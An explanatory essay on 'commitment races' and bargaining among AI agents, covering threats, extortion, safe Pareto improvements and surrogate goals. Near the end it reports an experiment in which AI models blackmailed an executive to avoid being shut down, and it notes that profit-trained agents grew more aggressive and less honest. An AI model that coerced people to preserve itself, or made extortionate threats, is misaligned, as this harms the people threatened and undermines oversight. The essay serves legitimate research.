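In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) warned that advanced AI systems might bind themselves before they had worked out any such common standard. In a commitment race, each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. Kokotajlo introduced his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", but added a year later that he thought the problem was among the most important to think about.

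His argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. It is also a coward, because it gives in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

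Who moves "first" here depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on when it chooses. If A learns that B has bound itself to 80 points, A will settle for 20, even if A could have bound itself years earlier. If A instead binds itself to 80 points without checking what B has done, and B then finds out, B will settle for 20. Information that would be harmless to an agent acting alone can therefore hurt it in bargaining, so it may prefer not to know what others have done.

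Thinking can also put an agent at a disadvantage, because an agent that can predict its opponent may discover the opponent's commitment by reasoning alone, before the two have had any contact. It is therefore safest for the agent to commit before it has thought very hard, which is also when it is most likely to choose badly. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early.

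An agent could make many commitments at once by becoming "updateless", which means always following the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Kokotajlo thinks consequentialists would have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as they could. He once resolved to be updateless himself, but he writes in *The Commitment Races problem* that he is now glad he "couldn't actually commit to anything then."

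Even purely defensive commitments can lead to conflict. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems with general abilities at or above human level each think for a while about game theory, then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war. In the earlier example, players with these two standards merely failed to agree, but these systems have also committed themselves to punishing what they see as bullying.

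*A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a subtler reason to avoid learning about the other side's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program that makes her demands depend on Bob's, but she can't yet prove to him that she has adopted it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand. He would do this only if he expected her to hear about it and adjust, so she can discourage him by showing him that she has made herself unable to find out. Schelling's unreachable bargainer has the same advantage. But Bob can do the same, and then neither of them can learn in time that their demands conflict.

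### Would competent agents do this?

One objection is that an intelligent system would foresee the war and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the system will weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of going first, and that the benefit of going first pushes it to commit before it is wise enough to choose well. He compares it to a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was fortunate that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

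People could also commit themselves to terrible threats, but they seldom do. Kokotajlo argues that commitment may be easier for AI systems, which might only need to change their code, whereas few people can make themselves vow lifelong revenge. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against, and so less deterred from making threats. He later pointed out that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. This comparison is reassuring only if something suppresses threats among AI systems in the same way.

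Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that competent reasoners would reward whoever commits first. If A expects B to refuse any demand that A adopted to make B give way, A gains nothing by adopting it, so a sensible agent won't race to commit first.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he doubted whether the systems people actually build would. Standard theories of rational choice tell an agent to make the best reply to whatever the others have done, so it gives in to those who commit first. Developers might deliberately give a system this rule, or the system might pick it up from its surroundings. Because the rule works well for an agent acting alone, it might go uncorrected until the agent is already in a race to commit. Wei Dai, who devised one of the best-known updateless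 decision theories, is more pessimistic. He is not sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and has made little progress on the problem since 2009.

Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful about the agents themselves. Bullying is worthwhile only if most potential victims are cowards, and he now expects realistic agents to have defences, which they might learn from experience or from human ideas of fairness. Suppose some opponents in the 100-point game will split evenly but never accept 20, while the rest give in. A bully committed to demanding 80 does better than someone who always splits evenly only if fewer than 37.5 percent of opponents refuse 20. If the bully loses 100 points in a collision, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. Kokotajlo adds that other agents might gang up on bullies in advance. He expects AI systems to manage these conflicts better than people do, but still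 considers the risk unacceptably high.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, objects that such defences work only against bullies who respond to them. An aggressive agent may have committed itself before it knew how many opponents would resist, and it may refuse to reconsider for fear of losing bargaining power. The commitment could still have been a good bet when the agent made it. An opponent that never gives in will not be exploited, but it can still end up in a ruinous fight. Kokotajlo accepted this point. DiGiovanni suspects that few agents would make such commitments, since they would need extreme values and little to lose.

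DiGiovanni also argues that competence at other problems does not guarantee competence at commitment races. An agent working alone is rarely harmed by knowing more, so such work gives it no reason to suspect that information could hurt it. Learning to cooperate is not enough either. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can easily recognise the cooperative outcome, but in bargaining, both prefer many outcomes to a fight and disagree about which to choose. Training may offer few examples of commitment races, and an agent may get no second chance after a serious one.

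This seems a fair reply to anyone who infers that an agent will bargain well because it is generally intelligent. It doesn't show that capable agents would bargain badly, and nobody has yet observed a commitment race between AI systems that could really bind themselves.

### Does greater capability prevent collisions?

AI agents' commitments would collide less often only if the agents got better at discovering each other's commitments faster than they got better at making them, and only if they were willing to look. Suppose they could exchange messages a hundred times faster than Schelling's letter writers. If they still took ten days to bind themselves, their commitments would collide only about 0.2 percent of the time instead of 19 percent. But if they also bound themselves a hundred times faster, the figure would still be 19 percent.

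Stronger commitments can have either effect, as in Crawford's model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make them "dual-use". An AI system could earn trust by binding itself to erase private information, but the same ability could enable extortion and make it impossible to back out when something goes wrong. Reliable commitments can protect an even split if both agents expect one, but they turn a dispute into a permanent loss if each agent hopes the other will yield.

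Better forecasting would help more dependably. Agents that know how likely their opponents are to be firm, and how bad a collision would be, will seldom risk one. But they may have trouble learning this from experience, because nobody has tried the most important commitments before. Forecasting also can't settle which standard of fairness to use.

Developers may choose their agents' commitments for them. DiGiovanni worries that they will choose badly and lock those choices into early systems, for instance by training a system to insist on a fair division with no safeguard in case others define fairness differently. If two companies lock their agents into incompatible standards, the agents will conflict however intelligent they are.

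## What takes away the advantage of being unreasonable?

An unreasonable bargainer gets his way only if somebody gives in to him. The oldest remedies therefore work by preventing people from giving in.

### Making it impossible or illegal to comply

Until 1872 British voters declared their choices in public, and a landlord could evict a tenant who voted for the wrong candidate. After the ballot became secret, he could still evict tenants, but he didn't know which ones had disobeyed him. For the tenant, Schelling explained, "any punishment would be unrelated to the way he actually voted." Under the critical-risk rule, a tenant who is equally likely to lose his home whether or not he obeys has no reason to obey, however much he fears eviction.

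Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory to protect tenants from a landlord's threats. If voters could choose to reveal their ballots, the landlord could order his tenants to do so and treat a refusal as disobedience. A phone camera in the polling booth creates the same weakness. Secrecy also doesn't help much against a landlord who threatens a whole village and then checks the published total.

The old English law against paying tribute to coastal pirates left people able to pay but penalized them for it. Suppose a village would lose 10 by paying and 50 in a raid, so it pays if it thinks a raid is more than 20 percent likely. If the Crown punishes payment with a further loss of 45, the village loses 55 by paying and does better to refuse even if a raid is certain. Pirates who know this have no reason to make the threat. But they may not have heard of the law, or may expect the village to pay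 in secret. If they raid the village anyway, it suffers for the benefit of other villages. Italy tried something similar in 1991, when it began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families. Kidnappings for ransom became rarer, although they had already been declining for years.

A person can also protect himself from threats by making himself unable to pay. Schelling's suggestions included having one's assets legally impounded and breaking the hand one uses to sign cheques.

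An AI agent may find it harder than a voter does to hide whether it complied with a demand. If it can earn a partner's trust by showing its code and records, an extortionist can demand to see them too.

These protections work better against extortion than in haggling. A law that barred the seller from accepting less than $18,000 would defeat the house buyer's bet, but it would also prevent a sale to an honest buyer who had only $17,000.

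### Refusing some of the time

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a more flexible defence in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. His example was a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which constant cooperation gives each player 12 points and constant defection gives each 8. If an opponent insists on a deal that gives him 14 and the agent 9, the agent should refuse, since accepting would encourage such demands. But it could accept a deal that gives the opponent 11 and itself 10, because he would have done better by asking for 12 each.

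He later turned this into a probabilistic rule, which *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (Samin, 2024) applies to threats in general. Suppose A claims 80 of the 100 points and B thinks 50 is fair. B accepts with a probability just under 50/80, or 62.5 percent. If B accepts 60 percent of the time, A averages 48, less than the 50 a fair claim would have brought. B averages 12, compared with 20 for always giving in and nothing for always refusing. The table shows the most lenient version of the rule, and B has to accept slightly less often than this for A to lose by overclaiming.

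| A claims | B accepts | B averages | B would get by always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 40 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 | 30 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 20 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 | 10 |

People may already do something like this without calculating. In the high-stakes ultimatum game described at the start, responders accepted 20 of the 32 offers below 250 out of 1,000 (62.5 percent). At that rate, a proposer who tried to keep 800 would average 500, the same as he would get from an even split that the responder was sure to accept.

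B can refuse less often when a failed deal is worse. If each player loses 100 points when the deal fails, B can accept a claim of 80 up to 83 percent of the time without making that claim profitable. But B loses far more with each refusal, so its average payoff falls to about zero.

The rule is itself a commitment, so it works only if A believes that B will follow it. Nobody seems to have derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice. In the discussion of Samin's post, one reader recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem.

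In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni objects that this rule, like other defences against bullies, deters only opponents who respond to it. If A has committed to 80 regardless, B loses 8 points on average by following the rule and prevents nothing, though B may still gain if later opponents hear what happened.

Randomly refusing unfair claims may also fail to deter them if A can make a second offer. Suppose B accepts a claim of 90 with a probability of 55 percent and, after refusing one unfair claim, will consider only an even split. A can claim 90, fall back on 50 if B refuses, and average 72, which is more than the 50 from proposing an even split at the start. One of Samin's readers raised this problem, and a reply suggested that B should reject all such opening offers and randomise only over the last one. But people sometimes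 improve an offer for innocent reasons, perhaps because another buyer has dropped out, and B may not be able to tell which offer is the last.

Players who aren't trying to cheat each other can still lose a lot if they disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, where A can use no more than 50 of the 100 points, A favours 50 each, while B favours 33 for A and 67 for itself. If B claims its 67, A accepts just under 75 percent of the time, so about a quarter of their deals fail.

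Stuart Armstrong suggested a way around this in reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 post. Each player gets the share that the *other* player thinks is fair for them, so A gets 33 and B gets 50. They waste 17 points, but the deal goes through. Neither can gain by exaggerating what it deserves, since a player's idea of fairness determines only the other's share. Another commenter objected that each player could then reduce the other's share without losing anything itself, which would make spite and blackmail easy. In Yudkowsky's version, a player who insists on a more selfish standard always loses something.

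### Agreements that both sides must sign

B can adopt a rule of refusal without A's consent, just as A can commit itself to 80 without B's. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that commitments requiring everyone's consent would favour cooperation more than one-sided ones do. An ordinary contract does not necessarily require the consent of everyone it affects. Schelling's house buyer made his bet with a willing partner, but the seller it targeted never agreed to it. To prevent such bets, courts would have to stop enforcing contracts that weaken an outsider's bargaining position. They might struggle to distinguish these from ordinary business arrangements, such as a board's instruction to its agent not to pay more than $16,000.

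The two sides could also agree in advance to let an arbitrator decide. An arbitrator who tends to split the difference rewards extreme claims. If A claims 80 and B offers 50, A gets 65. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salary disputes, the arbitrator must choose one of the two proposals. An arbitrator who thinks A deserves 55 will then choose B's offer of 50 over A's claim of 80, but would have chosen A's claim if it had been 58.

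Someone who expects to win by being stubborn has little reason to accept arbitration. Suppose a mediator proposes to toss a coin to decide which player in the 100-point game gets 80 and which gets 20, so that each would get 50 on average. A player who thinks the other is less than 37.5 percent likely to stand firm expects more than 50 from standing firm, and will turn the mediator down.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a general limit on joint commitments. If both players expect to win, no division of the points looks like an improvement to both. Even a player who privately expects to lose has a reason to claim that they expect to win.

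### Bargaining as before, with less damage

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes people who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each person tells his representative to play as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether these people can jointly change their instructions in a way that is sure to help, without predicting what the representatives will do.

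For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. This would avoid the war without making either side's prospects worse.

Making disagreement less harmful can backfire. Suppose the players in the 100-point game arrange to get 10 points each, instead of nothing, when both are firm. Firmness is now less risky, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each is firm 75 percent of the time instead of 60. They are both firm 56 percent of the time, up from 36, and each player's average falls from 32 points to 27.5. The arrangement helps only if the players keep bargaining as if they would get nothing when both are firm. Both would then still be firm 36 percent of the time, and each player's average would rise to 35.6.

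Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way to take away the advantage of being unreasonable without changing what the players care about. The players first sign a contract, then bargain with tokens, for instance by writing "firm" or "flexible" on slips of paper. The contract turns each pair of slips into real actions and payments. It must preserve the structure of the original game, so that the players have no reason to choose differently with tokens than they would have without them. The earlier *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), also by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, covers such token games for players whose promises others can check only afterwards.

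In the 100-point game, points are wasted only in a collision, when both players write "firm". The players can't keep those points for themselves without making collisions more attractive, but they can sell them to an outsider. Under the contract, if both write "firm", they split the 100 points evenly and then hand them all to the outsider. A collision still leaves the players with nothing, so their incentives don't change. An outsider who expects a collision 36 percent of the time will pay up to 36 points for this contract. If the players get the full 36 and share it equally, each averages 32 points from the game and 18 from the sale, for a total of 50. Together they average the full 100 points without either having to be less stubborn.

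The scheme requires conditions that real bargaining may not meet. The points must be transferable, like money, and the players must be able to bind themselves to the contract. The outsider must be unable to influence the bargaining, since he profits when it fails. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to collide. The outsider's price must stay hidden until the bargaining is over, or the players might learn from it how firm he expects them to be.

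Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested simpler schemes on random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. Token games produced improvements far more often when the players could also pay each other. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because they let the players shift the gains between them.

### Decoys for threats

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for extortion. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), suggested giving an agent an additional goal that its owner doesn't care about, to serve as a "honeypot" for threats. He coined the term, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and notes that Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

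Suppose an extortionist demands 10 from a company and threatens to spend 5 wrecking machinery worth 50 if it refuses. The company's AI agent pays 80 percent of the time, and otherwise he carries out the threat. On average the company loses 18 and he gains 7. Now suppose the company makes its agent as averse to the extortionist burning 4 of his own money as it is to losing the machinery. He switches to threatening to burn the money, which is cheaper for him, and the agent still pays 80 percent of the time. When it doesn't, he burns his money and the machinery survives. The company's average loss falls to 8, and his average gain rises to 7.2.

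The extortionist still profits, slightly more than before, so a surrogate goal does not discourage him. It protects the company only when a threat fails.

The agent must also take the threat to burn money exactly as seriously as the threat to the machinery. If it is less willing to pay when the threatener targets the money, he will go back to threatening the machinery. If it is more willing, he has a reason to threaten the agent more often. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes private information as a major obstacle, because one side or the other will usually be unsure how attractive the two threats are. Researchers have begun to build surrogate goals of the money-burning kind into language models, using prompts, further training and additional software around the model.

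### Would each side adopt one?

All parties are better off if they adopt the same safe Pareto improvement, but each may still refuse. A tough bargainer may worry that agreeing to one will make it look soft, and the parties may prefer different improvements. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé addressed both problems for programs that read each other's code before bargaining, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

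Each program has a default demand. The two programs work out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result is wasteful, each announces a set of outcomes that it would accept and that are better for both. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they keep their defaults. A program can make its set depend on the other's set to avoid offering more than it needs to.

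They proved that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to fall back to a guaranteed minimum, which is the least that player gets in any efficient outcome (one where nobody can gain without someone else losing). In the 100-point game this minimum is 20 points, so two firm players would each get at least 20 instead of nothing. Accepting this fallback doesn't weaken A's position, because B gets no more from it than from giving in. If A offered B something better, B would have a reason to reject A's favourite outcome and hold out for the offer. They also showed that players can't, in general, be guaranteed more than this minimum. If one efficient outcome leaves a player with nothing, that player's guaranteed minimum is zero, though that may still be much better than a war.

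The proof assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly and that both players know all the payoffs. It also assumes that a player who is indifferent will allow renegotiation, and that each player is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If A thought B would treat this willingness as weakness and demand more, A might prefer to do without the fallback.

Players may also demand more because they know they have the fallback. In the 100-point game, a player with a fallback of 20 loses nothing by being firm, since a flexible player who meets a firm one also gets only 20. If both players take this into account, they will always be firm and get 20 each, down from an average of 32 without the fallback. The fallback is sure to help only if players make the same demands they would have made without it.

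The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. In an April 2026 research agenda, it argues that agents will join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't encourage their opponents to ask for more. An agent could promise not to ask for more, but DiGiovanni's 2023 post explains that this promise is hard to verify because the agent would have to prove what it would have demanded if the other side had stayed out.

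The Center expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that the systems or their developers could rule these out by mistake. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had left no human alive to approve it. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would close off these options. In its informal experience, most models reason poorly about the subject even when given plenty of background material.

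### Could developers train agents not to threaten?

If AI agents neither made threats nor gave in to them, they would have less need for decoys and fallbacks. To build such agents, a developer would first have to define what counts as a threat. Schelling noted that friends in a negotiation threaten each other with disagreement, and that a shop backs up its price with the threat of "no sale". An agent that could not make threats of this kind would have to accept any price.

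Readers of Samin's post discussed defining a threat more narrowly, as a harm that someone would inflict only to change another's behaviour. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is not making a threat in this sense, because it wants the money back in any case. To apply this definition, an agent has to know what the other side would otherwise have done, which the other side can disguise. One reader gave the example of a company that handles complaints through staff who have no authority to grant them. A developer could also train a classifier to recognise exploitation, but an opponent able to simulate the agent could search for demands that the classifier misses.

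Models can resort to threats without being trained to extort. In 2025 Anthropic gave leading models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who was having an affair was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. Developers have since replaced both models, and the researchers designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents would make threats in ordinary business. Commercial training may also encourage such behavior. In the bargaining experiments with cheap goods, rewarding agents for profit made them more aggressive and less honest.

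Training agents never to reward threats raises the same difficulty as the law against paying pirates. A developer with millions of customers might want all its agents to refuse, so that extortionists learn to leave them alone, but a customer would probably want his own agent to pay if an extortionist were about to publish his medical records.
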